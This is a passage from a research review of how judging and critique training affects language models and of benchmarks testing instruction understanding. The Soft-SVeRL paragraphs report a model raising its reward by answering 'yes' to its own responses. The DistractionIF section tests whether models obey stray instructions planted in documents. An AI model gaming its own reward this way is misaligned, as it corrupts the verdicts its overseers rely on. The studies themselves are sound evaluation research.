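A second copy of Qwen3-8B attempted difficult mathematics problems and used the judge's feedback to revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds. On problems it had originally solved sometimes, but less than 20% of the time, its accuracy reached 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with an untrained one. Training the judge on verdicts alone helped only marginally. When Wu and Raghunathan replaced the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, written feedback from the untrained judge still raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only telling the model that its solution appeared to be wrong, and feedback from the trained judge added another 3.2 points.

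These gains come from having a judge at test time. To see whether feedback could produce a lasting improvement, Wu and Raghunathan took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its solutions using the judge's feedback. Its first attempts improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the same group of problems, even without a judge. Further ordinary training did not produce a similar gain.

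However, most of this improvement didn't require a trained judge. Averaged over these problems and an even harder group, accuracy on first attempts rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained judge's feedback and to 29.8% with the solver's own feedback. Practice at correcting mistakes therefore seems to account for about four fifths of the gain. The trained judge helped more when the solver could revise its answers at test time, raising final accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for self-feedback.

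Training a model to write critiques is closer to a meta-task, because the model is trained to judge answers rather than give them. For *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 answers, many of them wrong, to questions mostly about mathematics and science. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained to reproduce these critiques averaged 57.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 when trained on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions and 37.8 before either kind of training. The critiques can include corrections, so the model may have learned some mathematics directly from them. Even so, the comparison suggests that explanations of mistakes can be better training material than correct answers.

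### Tests in instruction following

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of adding judgements to ordinary instruction data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of people's requests and answers, with and without 1,630 evaluation examples. In each evaluation example, the model reads a request and a response, then writes a short justification and a score out of five. An earlier version of the model wrote these evaluations, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

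The evaluation examples made the model a much better judge, raising its agreement with human preferences between pairs of responses from 65.1% to 78.7%. But its own responses did not clearly improve. When GPT-4 compared responses to 256 requests, the version trained with evaluation examples won 30.5% of the time and the version trained without them won 30.9%, with the rest tied. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded out of ten, the version with the examples scored 6.78 and the version without them scored 6.85. With so few requests, the difference in win rates has a margin of error of about ten points, so the comparison doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

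A side result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fits the findings from mathematics. The model scored 60.3 when its training included the evaluation examples and 50.7 when it did not. The original Llama 2 had scored 56.8, so much of the difference comes from avoiding a drop below the original score. Practice at writing justifications may have preserved the model's reasoning.

The evaluation examples did help indirectly, because better judging improved the training data, as a separate compliance classifier also does. Yuan and colleagues had the model score its own responses and then trained it on the resulting preferences. After one round, GPT-4 preferred the new model to its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and the predecessor in 11.7%. Models trained without the evaluation examples improved much less, partly because they tended to score responses four out of five, which left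 few usable preferences. Responses also more than doubled in length over two rounds, which may have influenced GPT-4's verdicts.

Critique training gave a mixed result. On IFEval, the Qwen mathematics model scored 33.5% after training on critiques, hardly better than the 32.8% for the best version trained on answers. It scored 26.6% before training. The gain on MT-Bench was much larger, at 6.49 against 5.41, but better reasoning could account for some of it, because MT-Bench includes mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

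The most encouraging direct result comes from Duo and colleagues, whose model's IFEval score rose from 80.6% to 85.9% after training only on judgements of mathematics solutions. The gain was about 29 of the 541 prompts, more than random variation between prompts would usually produce. They suggest that tasks with strict requirements may benefit from more explicit checking. If so, the habit of checking carried over from mathematics. But the gain disappeared in the version with a mixed first stage, and they don't report repeated training runs.

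A model can get better at judging responses while getting worse at answering requests. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B only on ranking responses and solving mathematics and coding problems. Its score on RewardBench, a test of judging, rose from 57.2 to 85.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, fell from 41.6 to 31.4. The mathematics and coding training could have caused the drop, but the large improvement in judging did not prevent it.

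When the training also included general requests and the model scored its own responses, it reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval. A comparison model trained on scores from a separate reward model reached 42.2. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two skills developing together. It could also come entirely from a better reward, since the model learned to judge while training on its own judgements.

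Training a model to judge its own responses can make it worse at following instructions. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write responses and to judge them against a checklist of requirements. With no outside check on its verdicts, the model could raise its reward by answering "yes" more often, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

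To prevent this, Dash and colleagues added judging examples with known labels, confident verdicts on the model's own recent responses, and a penalty for saying "yes" to responses that failed the checklist. The IFEval score then rose to 77.0% in 100 steps. When they used the original model as a fixed judge, 200 steps of training produced no improvement, so learning to judge helped here, though again the benefit may have come through the reward. Larger, separate judges raised the score much more, to 82.4% and 84.0% in 200 steps.

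Meta-tasks don't carry the same risk, because their labels don't depend on the model's opinion.

### How far the mathematics results carry over

Judging whether a reply follows an instruction often takes much less work than writing one that does. A model can count the words in a finished reply without practising how to write a good reply within the limit. The argument that rewarding correct verdicts also rewards solving is therefore weaker for many instructions than for mathematics. It applies best when checking and writing require the same reasoning, such as working out a price and checking that it meets a budget.

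The mathematics experiments also used a different form of training, in which reinforcement learning shaped the reasoning that came before each verdict. The models used the same kind of reasoning to solve problems. The original meta-tasks required only one-word answers, so they gave a model no practice at explaining errors, and in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments explaining errors mattered more than giving verdicts. A current reasoning model could compare the instruction and the output in writing before answering a meta-task item, and might gain more from the exercise than DIAL-BART0 could.

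Labels are also less reliable for meta-tasks than for mathematics. A program can usually check a mathematics answer against the reference, but a meta-task can include distractors that also fit the output. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of at most 7 billion parameters, which they list as limitations, and they say it remains open whether the effect extends to other subjects.

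None of these experiments trained a model only on correctly labelled judgements of compliance and then tested how well it followed instructions by itself. Dash and colleagues came close, but their training objective adds a reward for writing to the reward for judging. Removing the writing reward would provide this test.

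## Testing instruction understanding and reliability in current models

Gupta and colleagues designed instruction selection as a training exercise, but it can also test models that weren't trained on it. In 2024, the best models could pick out the right instruction when the alternatives were unrelated, but most did little better than guessing when the alternatives differed in one detail. Newer tests measure whether a model ignores stray instructions, whether it still complies after a small change to the request, and whether it will go against the usual goal of a familiar task when told to. A model can score well on these tests without understanding the instruction, and it may score badly because it has trouble with counting or formatting.

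### Choosing the instruction behind a response

In *Find the Intention of Instruction*, Hyeonseok Moon and colleagues introduce IoInst, a selection benchmark with 631 items. Each item has a response and four candidate instructions, and the model must write out the candidate that produced the response. The test has three versions. In the random version, the distractors are arbitrary instructions from a pool. In the semantic version, they are the three instructions in the pool closest in meaning to the right one. In the attribute version, all four candidates make the same request, but each adds a different requirement, and the response should meet only one of them. For one response, a 70-word story about a lazy elephant, the right candidate might ask for more than 50 words and a distractor for more than 100.

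A model can fail by choosing the wrong candidate, or by carrying out one of the candidates instead of choosing. Asked to paraphrase the sentence "Write a creative poem about a turtle", for example, a model may write the poem. Three scores separate these errors:

- ACC₁ is the share of items on which the model gives the right candidate.
- ACC₂ is the share on which it gives any of the four candidates.
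- ACC₁ʳᵉˡ is ACC₁ divided by ACC₂, or how often the model is right when it does choose.

If a model gives a candidate on 80 out of 100 items and is right on 60, it scores 60% for correct answers across all items, 80% for items where it gives a candidate, and 75% for correct answers among those items. Guessing among the candidates would make the last score 25%.

| Model | Random, ACC₁ | Semantic, ACC₁ | Attribute, ACC₁ | Attribute, ACC₂ | Attribute, ACC₁ʳᵉˡ |
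|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 35.75 | 32.40 | 17.37 | 47.38 | 36.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.67 | 47.86 | 11.28 | 31.06 | 36.29 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.45 | 49.45 | 51.47 | 72.55 | 70.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.66 | 68.21 | 23.58 | 73.28 | 32.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.02 | 70.11 | 28.68 | 85.42 | 33.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.48 | 84.28 | 38.60 | 91.78 | 42.06 |
| GPT-4o | 95.31 | 92.30 | 48.74 | 97.93 | 49.77 |

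GPT-4o did very well on the random and semantic versions, though the benchmark's cleaning process slightly favours it. Moon and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's mistakes in three rounds and replaced any distractor that also fitted the response, so flaws that misled only other models could have remained.

On the attribute version, GPT-4o almost always chose a candidate but was right only half the time. Moon and colleagues take such results as evidence that models still struggle to connect an instruction with its response. But many of the added requirements concern the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and half of the prompts come from a group that typically tells the model to answer without explanation. A model may interpret "more than 100 words" correctly and still misjudge the length of a story. Separate scores for counting and for simpler features, such as whether the response contains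 a comma, would help to distinguish poor understanding from poor counting.

Some attribute items may also have two right answers. The published list of requirements that the elephant story breaks includes using fewer than two fully capitalised words. The story has none, so it meets this requirement, which also appears in the list of those it satisfies.

Gemma-7B's score of 70.94 may be an artefact of the scoring. An output counts as a match if at least 90% of its words appear, in order, in the right candidate. All four candidates share the main request, so if a model copied only that part and left out the added requirement, its output would still count as a match. Moon and colleagues instead regard the score as a distinctive strength of Gemma. Inspecting the model's outputs could confirm their interpretation.

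### Wording, examples and answer format

Moon and colleagues wrote the request to choose in 16 ways. Averaged over all models and versions of the test, ACC₁ was 62.6% with the best wording and 39.0% with the worst. Most of this gap arose because the models made a choice less often with the worst wording. ACC₂ fell from 80.3% to 53.8%, while accuracy among the choices made fell only from 76.6% to 69.7%. Detailed wordings gave slightly better and steadier results on average, but the best single wording was a simple one.

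How often models failed to choose also depended on the candidates. They failed 94% of the time when one candidate asked them to identify the main clause of a sentence, but never when one was "Suggest a method for building self-confidence".

Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the scores, and more examples lowered them further. Moon and colleagues suggest that the examples acted as distractors, because each one added several instructions to the prompt.

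In another experiment, all four candidates were wrong. GPT-4o still chose one 97% of the time, spreading its choices evenly over the four positions. The prompt offered no way to reject them all, so choosing one isn't really an error, but a selection score therefore can't show whether the model would classify its choice as correct. The yes-or-no question in the instruction binary task would be more informative.

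Selection tests with labelled options also need a check for sensitivity to label style. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports significant drops in performance on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro when only the style of the option labels changes, such as from letters to Roman numerals. IoInst largely avoids this problem because the model has to answer with the text of the instruction.

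### Newer models and stray instructions

No one appears to have published IoInst scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is DistractionIF, a benchmark from *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) that tests whether models mistakenly obey instructions that are only part of the material. Each model was given a task, such as translating a document or extracting information from it. The document contained three stray notes that resembled instructions, such as "Output as JSON". A model passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes.

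Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the time, while the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and other leading proprietary models generally did better, but none was fully robust. The strict scoring makes failures look more frequent than they are. If the notes were the only cause of failure and had independent effects, the largest Qwen3 model would have ignored each one 72% of the time.

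In IoInst, by contrast, stronger models were mostly less likely to obey a candidate. One likely reason is that the IoInst prompt presents the candidates as options, whereas a formatting note in a document could plausibly come from the user. Su and colleagues attribute larger models' lower scores on such notes to reading too much into them. A small model may pass because it doesn't connect the note with its task, so its higher score isn't good evidence of better understanding.

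Reasoning before the answer improved results in all three Qwen3 models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, but worsened them in the other Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with a reward for meeting all the criteria improved robustness by up to 15.5%, with no loss in general instruction following, so the weakness seems to depend partly on what training rewards.

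### Finding, checking and following the same instructions

*TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models could find the customer-service rule that applies, act on it, and notice when an agent breaks it. The researchers took conversations between people playing customers and agents, and had a language model write an instruction document for each of 55 customer needs. A typical document on returns has nested conditions, such as letting silver members return items within six months and guests within 30 days.

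In the finding task, the model reads part of a conversation and picks the relevant document and the agent's next action. In the checking task, it decides whether a reply complies with the instructions. To make violations, Ghazarian and colleagues altered a number, action or condition in a document and had a model rewrite the original reply to match the altered document. People confirmed 1,982 of the 2,288 violations, and the test pairs these with an equal number of human replies. In the writing task, the model reads the right document and writes the next reply, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether it complies.

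The scores below are for English conversations with the documents in nested form.

| Model | Right document | Right document and action | Detecting violations | Compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.1 | 39.3 | 76.1 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later version | 73.1 | 33.1 | 72.2 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier version | 64.9 | 29.6 | 68.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 31.2 | 70.5 | 22.7 |
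| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 22.2 | 69.7 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4 | 13.6 | 72.8 | 14.4 |

Models that are better at one of the three abilities aren't clearly better at the others. Ranking the six models on each task gives a correlation of 0.31 between finding and checking, 0.54 between finding and writing, and 0.09 between checking and writing. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. Within the Claude family, newer versions were better at finding and checking, while their writing scores were already close to the maximum.

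Qwen3-14B appears to select well and comply badly, but its poor compliance may not be due to poor understanding. Ghazarian and colleagues note that some smaller models often ignored the required output format, which lowered their compliance rates. Llama's results fit this explanation, since its compliance rate was 14% in English and 58% in German. Its low score for finding documents is also suspect, because the score rose from 20% to 66% when the prompt asked for two documents instead of one.

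Gemma was weaker at finding the document but complied about 90% of the time once it had the right one. A model could comply without relying much on the document, because many good customer service replies are routine. Asking for an order number is often correct whatever the instructions say. The altered documents from the checking task would allow a better test. If a model's reply changed to match an altered document, the model would clearly be using the instruction.

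The judge's errors also limit what we can conclude from the writing scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge, was right on only 76.1% of the checking items. If it makes errors at the same rate when judging new replies, then to have passed 95.3% of its own, it must accept at least 95% of compliant replies and therefore between 43% and 48% of violations. Its true compliance rate would still be at least 91%, so its high score probably reflects real compliance. But errors on that scale could make the differences between models look roughly half as large as they are, and the judge may also be more lenient with its own replies.

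Ghazarian and colleagues also tried a second check, which resembles the exercise of generating the instruction. The model wrote down the rule that the reply seemed to follow, then compared it with the document. This was less accurate for five of the six models and almost the same for the sixth. Llama's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 56.4%. Several rules can fit a single reply, so writing one down first adds another chance of error.

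### Small changes to a request

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes a useful way to think about reliability. It splits the variation in a model's responses into three parts:

total variation = effect of intent + effect of wording + remaining randomness

Understanding should appear as a large effect of intent and a small effect of wording.

Dong and colleagues added nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add requirements, and three change details or the task. Their measure, reliable@k, counts a group of k prompts as a success only if the model passes every one. They tested 46 models, generally taking the most probable next token at each step. The middle columns below each cover the original prompt and its three variants of one kind.

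| Model | Original prompt | Rewordings | Extra requirement | Changed detail or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Rewording did the least damage. Models had more trouble with an extra requirement, even though the scoring ignored whether they met it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the added requirement makes the response harder to plan.

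They emphasise the relative drop from the original score to the score on all ten, which was 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. Some of that drop comes from having ten chances to fail, so comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. Gemma 3 27B passed 84.3% of the original prompts and passed all ten versions 61.6% of the time, while another open model passed 83.9% of the originals but passed all ten versions only about 47% of the time.

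Because the model answers each version only once, these scores can't separate sensitivity to wording from random variation between responses. Running the original prompt ten times with some randomness would show how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. Another experiment suggests that execution is a large part of the problem, since a small model could often comply with an instruction but didn't do so every time. When Dong and colleagues sampled three responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed, Qwen3-4B beat the single-response score of Llama 3.3 70B.

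Models were also poor at predicting their own compliance. Dong and colleagues asked two models how confident they were that they would follow each prompt, then measured how often the models had given a higher rating to a prompt they later followed than to one they didn't. The results were 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations from before they answered reached 0.76 for both. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the models would comply, but the models' stated confidence barely reflected it.

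Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the IFEval prompts raised its score on all ten versions above 45%, while training on the more general Alpaca data slightly lowered it. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates of test prompts from the IFEval variants, so some of this gain may come from training on near-copies of test prompts.

### Acting against a familiar goal

Reversing the instruction while keeping the input fixed is a more direct way to detect a model that ignores instructions. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

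A model that can't do the ordinary task might seem to obey by accident. Their instruction-following failure rate therefore counts only the inputs that the model gets right under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = P(correct answer under the conflicting instruction | correct answer under the ordinary instruction)

If a model answers 80 questions correctly under the ordinary instruction and still gives the correct answer to 60 of them when told to answer incorrectly, its failure rate is 75%. The table shows averages over three wordings of the instruction.

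| Model size | Reading questions (RACE-Middle) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MAWPS) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models were good at judging sentiment, but when told to reverse their judgments, they almost always answered as usual. On financial news, the 0.8-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time on the ordinary task but had a 98% failure rate on the reversed one. The largest model usually followed the reversal instruction, so the problem shrinks greatly with size, at least within this model family.

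At intermediate model sizes, averages hide large differences between wordings of the same instruction. On the financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had a mean failure rate of 57.3% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. These figures require a rate below about 7% with one wording and above 84% with another, so the model could clearly follow the instruction, but only when it was worded in certain ways.

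A low failure rate is weaker evidence than a high one. A model choosing at random would have a failure rate of 25% on the multiple-choice questions and 50% on sentiment. In arithmetic, a model avoids failure by giving any number other than the original answer, even if it isn't the doubled value. The arithmetic results for the smallest models are also based on few problems. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 MultiArith problems under the ordinary instruction.

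The set-up also left little room for reasoning. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode, and for multiple choice and sentiment they read only the probabilities of the first word of the answer. The models had to work out the usual answer and reverse it in one step. Some might have followed the instruction if they could have written out the usual answer first.

Another possible explanation is that a small model might understand a request for a wrong answer but fail to override what it learned in training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against the conventions of training data, notes that training data rarely contains requests for deliberately wrong answers. Instruction selection could help check this explanation. A researcher could show the model a question, the correct option as the output, and both the ordinary and the conflicting instruction,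 then ask which instruction the output follows. A model that chose correctly but still gave the usual answer when told to follow the conflicting instruction would probably have understood that instruction but been unable to act on it.
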